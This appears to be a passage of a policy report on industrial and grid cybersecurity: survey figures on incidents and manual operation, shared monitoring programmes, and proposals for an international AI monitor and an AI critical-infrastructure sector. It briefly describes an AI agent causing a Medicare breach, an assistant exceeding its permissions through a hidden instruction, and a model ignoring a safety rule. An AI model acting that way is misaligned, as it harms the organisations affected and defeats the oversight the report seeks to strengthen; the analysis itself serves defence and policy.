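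Muncaster reports that in the 2026 SANS results, the share of organisations with an incident rose from 22% the year before to 34%, the largest one-year rise SANS has recorded. (Zorz gives the increase as 1.7 times, which doesn't match those figures.) Safety effects rose from 8% to 13%.

Detection also slowed, with 41% of incidents caught within 24 hours. The earlier figure was more than half according to Zorz but almost half according to SANS' own 2025 release, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The sample also more than doubled, which may have changed the mix of organisations that answered. Better monitoring can also make detection look slower. If a new sensor reveals an intruder who has been inside for three months, that counts as a slow detection, but without the sensor the intruder would not have appeared in the survey.

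Only 15% of practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. CISA wants operators to prepare for weeks or months of isolation. Yet every security leader in a smaller SANS sample expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the whole business network.

Their exercises may explain some of this confidence. Leaders said they required business IT security staff in 83% of their industrial exercises, but plant managers, engineers and operators in only 58%. An exercise without the operators can't test whether they can run the plant by hand. For a company that plans to turn off its AI assistant in an emergency, the cheapest useful test may be to turn it off for a weekend and see what stops working.

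### Shared monitoring for small utilities

Many operators can't improve much alone. In the 2026 survey, dedicated industrial detection systems found 38% of incidents, more than any other method, but 43% of respondents cited budget as the main barrier to expanding them. In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create a severe risk. If 20 utilities shared five analysts, each utility would pay for only a quarter of an analyst.

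Two American programmes already work somewhat like this. In the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry place sensors on participating utilities' networks and compare the traffic with government intelligence. CISA's CyberSentry programme monitors the networks and industrial systems of critical infrastructure companies that volunteer.

Shared monitoring lets analysts compare events at different companies, which even a rich utility can't do alone. In the Polish attack, a shared centre with sensors at both the wind farm and the small heat plant could have connected the router login with the scans on the heat plant's network. The centre would still have needed somebody at the plant to answer the phone, since an outside analyst doesn't know when a contractor is due to visit.

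There seems to be no published count of intrusions that either American programme caught but its members' own tools missed, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Public funding can also lapse, and sensors that keep recording are of little use to a utility if nobody analyses the data. In July 2025 Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told a House hearing that the laboratory had stopped analysing CyberSentry data because its funding agreement had expired, although CISA said the programme was still operating.

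### When only the developer can see

The Australian government didn't hear about the June 2026 Medicare breach until September. During those months, officials couldn't use OpenAI's records to work out what the agent had reached or to block its way in.

A developer may be slow to report because nobody has searched the agent's logs, or because it has found something embarrassing and wants to confirm the facts first. Outsiders can't tell which. Bollinger and colleagues describe the general problem that the companies with the most useful signals, such as AI developers and cloud providers, have no duty to share them and don't always have an incentive to.

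The grid company could be in a similar position, because the vendor holds the full prompts and may be the first to see that a hidden instruction has worked. The company can insist on a contract that gives it its own copy of the logs and notice within, say, 24 hours of any sign that the assistant has exceeded its permissions. But a contract protects only the vendor's customers, and an agent can also harm organisations that have never dealt with its developer.

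Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor for AI systems that operate outside human control, in infrastructure or anywhere else. It would be independent of AI developers and of any one government. Researchers, agencies and individual specialists would contribute evidence, mostly from public sources such as incident databases, user reports and internet records. The monitor would look for early warnings, and other bodies would respond to incidents. Setting it up would cost about $50 million over two to three years, mainly from philanthropists, with limits on how much any one funder could give.

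The proposal's main weakness, which Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge, is that the monitor would have no power to demand private records. In the Medicare case, much of the evidence was probably in OpenAI's and the portal's logs, so a monitor that relied on public sources might have learned of the breach no sooner than the government did. They compare the monitoring to the International Atomic Energy Agency's collection of public information, but that agency also has inspectors with legal rights of access. The monitor would also be a target for spies and could lose its independence if it relied on developers for computing power.

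A central collection of incidents could still be useful. If three utilities in different countries reported that the same model had started ignoring a safety rule, the monitor might recognise a common cause that each had mistaken for a local fault. But a single grid company would spend far less and learn more by securing a contractual right to its own logs.

### An AI sector under CISA

*The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the US non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes making AI itself a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16. The sector would include model developers, data centres and chipmakers. A lead agency would coordinate security standards and share intelligence with companies, which would have to report incidents under CIRCIA. The report doesn't say which agency should lead, but co-author Jessica Maksimov named CISA in an interview for CyberScoop's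 *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. CISA already leads eight sectors and has experience with problems that span sectors.

The best argument for the proposal is that many utilities may depend on a few models from a few companies, so one compromised model could affect the grid, hospitals and banks at the same time. Each sector's agency would see only part of the problem. Designation would also give AI companies access to federal help, often free, such as threat intelligence and incident response.

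Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy. He also notes that a newer programme, ANCHOR-CI, already lets CISA call companies together quickly and add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, expects AI companies to receive the designation eventually, but warns that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

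In 2024 the government declined a similar request to make space a separate sector, partly because space systems were already part of so many others. The same could be said of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators for its main functions, whereas no agency has comparable authority over AI, and that dangers such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights have no parallel elsewhere. The distinction is reasonable, but it is a clearer argument for giving some agency authority over AI than for creating a seventeenth sector.

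Designation also wouldn't guarantee good oversight. CISA coordinates the existing sectors largely through voluntary partnerships, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains. When the sector agencies assessed AI's risks in early 2024, their guidance didn't have them fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely one was, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

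The proposed reporting duty might not have helped Australia either. CIRCIA mainly covers organisations that suffer an incident, and in the Medicare case the developer's agent caused one. Even if the final rule covered that, OpenAI would have reported to CISA, which would still have had to tell the Australian government.
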